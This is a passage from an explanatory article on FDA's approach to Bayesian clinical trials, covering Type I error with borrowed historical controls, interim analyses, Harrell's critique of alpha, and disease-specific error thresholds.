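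Friede and Röver argue that such figures describe an artificial long run, in which researchers keep drawing new controls while the earlier average never changes. They point out that if all the data were fixed as well as the true effect, the chance of rejecting H0 would be either 0 or 1, which would show nothing about the test. They calculate that the two control averages should rarely differ by more than 0.77 if the model is right. In their view, anyone who expects larger differences should change the model, for example by giving the earlier controls their own mean, rather than "tinker" with the threshold.

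This is a good argument when nobody selected the earlier data. But a company designing a trial usually knows how the earlier patients did, and it gains by choosing a group that did badly. The regulator then needs the error rate for the data the company submitted, which an average over data it might have submitted understates. FDA tries to prevent such selection by asking companies to fix their criteria for including studies in advance, and it suggests that they sometimes choose the borrowing method before seeing the earlier results. Changing the model also has a drawback, because a single earlier group gives almost no information about how much such groups usually differ, so that information has to come from another prior.

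### Repeated looks in simulated trials

Interim analyses raise the same question about which error rate to control. In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) simulated trials with up to 500 normally distributed measurements and a standard deviation of 1. Each trial stopped and declared the drug effective as soon as the posterior probability of a positive effect passed 0.95, which is more lenient than FDA's usual standard. The number of equally spaced looks at the data ranged from 1 to 500.

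The table compares a vague prior with a standard deviation of 10 and a sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, both centred on zero. The sceptical prior carries as much information as 400 measurements that average zero. The table gives power for a true effect of 0.11.

| Number of looks | Type I rate, vague prior | Power, vague prior | Type I rate, sceptical prior | Power, sceptical prior |
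|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1% | 61% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | 2% | 62% |
| 10 | 17% | 88% | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 31% | 92% | 3% | 69% |
| 500 | 40% | 93% | 4% | 70% |

The vague prior gives the same error rates as an uncorrected significance test. With the sceptical prior, the test has a low Type I error rate but misses more real effects. The 1/k bound for Bayes factors does not limit the Type I error rate here, because the rule tests only the direction of the effect. If a trial could continue indefinitely, its Type I error rate would tend to 100% even with the sceptical prior.

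The usual solution is a stricter threshold. With ten looks and the vague prior, a threshold of 0.988 brings the Type I error rate back to 5%. To keep 80% power, the maximum trial size must rise from 500 to 669 patients, but because the trial can stop early, it enrolls an average of 393 when the drug works. With 500 looks, the maximum rises to 840 and the average to 457.

Massonnaud and colleagues also calculated the odds that a drug works, given that the trial declared it effective. These odds depend on the prior of whoever is judging. If the company and the reviewer both use a prior with a standard deviation of 0.25, the odds fall from 332 to 1 with one look at the data to 22 to 1 with 500 looks. They conclude that repeated looks affect Bayesian trials no less than frequentist ones.

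That conclusion is too strong when everyone agrees on the prior. A posterior probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the drug works, and those odds still hold under constant monitoring. A single look often finds much stronger evidence than the threshold requires, while a constantly monitored trial stops as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold. The odds are much worse when the company and the reviewer disagree on the prior. If the company uses the vague prior and the reviewer expects effects of around 0.05, the reviewer's odds that the drug works fall from 19 to 1 with one look to 2.2 to 1 with 500. With 500 looks, the company reports a 95% probability that the drug works, while the reviewer's probability is about 69%.

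A company could also calibrate its trial to an error rate averaged over its own prior. With the prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a single analysis, Massonnaud and colleagues find that 121 measurements and a threshold of only 0.70 are enough to approve 80% of the drugs that work while limiting approvals to 5% of those that don't. The 5% average is low because most of the failures in that prior are clearly harmful drugs, which are easy to detect, but the same rule has a Type I error rate of 29% for a drug with no effect.

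### Harrell's objection to Type I error

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University and an adviser to FDA's drug centre, argues in his slides *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that α is not the probability of making an error. He describes α as the chance of a positive result when the drug has no effect, whereas a regulator needs the chance that a positive result "turns out to be nothing". Calculating α means assuming something about the drug that nobody can observe. The value of α also depends on how many times the researchers planned to look at the data, which has no bearing on whether the drug works.

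As with significance tests in general, the probability that a successful drug is useless is much higher than the Type I error rate when real effects are rare. If one drug in ten works and trials have a Type I error rate of 2.5% and a power of 90%, then 20% of the drugs that succeed will be useless.

Harrell also blames several practices for trials that run too long or end without a clear answer. One is dividing the permitted 2.5% among several looks at the data, in the false belief that this controls the chance of being wrong about a drug. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports Harrell's view that "wedding" Bayesian decisions to frequentist limits causes confusion, and adds that the exact effect of calibration is still unclear. In the children's trial example, however, calibration clearly removes the prior's influence on the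 decision.

FDA's draft gives 0.025 as the convention without justification, but Massonnaud and colleagues provide an argument for it. Under these rules a drug's chance of success rises with its true effect, so no useless or harmful drug is more likely to succeed than one with an effect of exactly zero. The Type I rate is therefore the highest share of useless or harmful drugs that can succeed, whatever anyone believes about the effects of new drugs, so a company and a reviewer with very different priors can both accept this limit.

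Harrell is right about what α means, and a regulator who wants to know how many approved drugs are useless has to use a prior. But the company that proposes the prior also profits from a positive result, so a limit that holds under every prior is useful to the regulator, even though it answers a less interesting question. This argument for the limit is weakest for borrowing, where the limit prevents the regulator from using relevant evidence that everybody accepts.

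### Setting the error rate by disease

A single limit of 2.5% also does not reflect how harmful each kind of error is. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to turning down an effective drug and a loss of K to approving an ineffective one. The regulator should then approve the drug when the posterior probability that it is ineffective is below 1/(1 + K), which is the loss-based threshold for Bayes factors expressed as a posterior probability.

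If a trial has 90% power at the 2.5% level, and half of the drugs tested have the expected effect while the other half have none, the best error rates for that trial are as follows.

| K | Best Type I error rate | Effective drugs turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 1.0% |

The usual Type I rate of 2.5% is best if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as turning down a useful one. That may be reasonable for a mild condition with several good treatments. For a disease that kills most patients within a year and has no treatment, K could be well below 1, and a Type I rate of 18% would be defensible. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used this kind of decision analysis to find the best significance level for particular diseases.

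The result also depends on how often drugs work. If only one in ten does, the 2.5% level is best when K is one third, so a regulator who keeps that level is already treating missing an effective drug as worse than approving an ineffective one.

Costs affect the size of a trial as well as its threshold. Sokolova and colleagues show that a standard power calculation and a Bayesian one can give the same sample size at every effect size. For example, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power needs 857 measurements to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and so does a Bayesian test with K = 1, even prior odds and a 92.8% chance of the right decision. The two tests still use different cut-offs, because the Bayesian one accepts an error rate of about 7% in each direction.

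The agreement no longer holds when the trial can stop early. In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, the design with the highest expected utility needed an average of 14 to 26 patients in each group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs, but it had much lower power. They think it most suitable for rare diseases and for children, where enrolling fewer patients matters most. A trial that small would also reveal few side effects, and in its draft FDA calls safety evidence essential whatever rule the company uses to show that the drug works.
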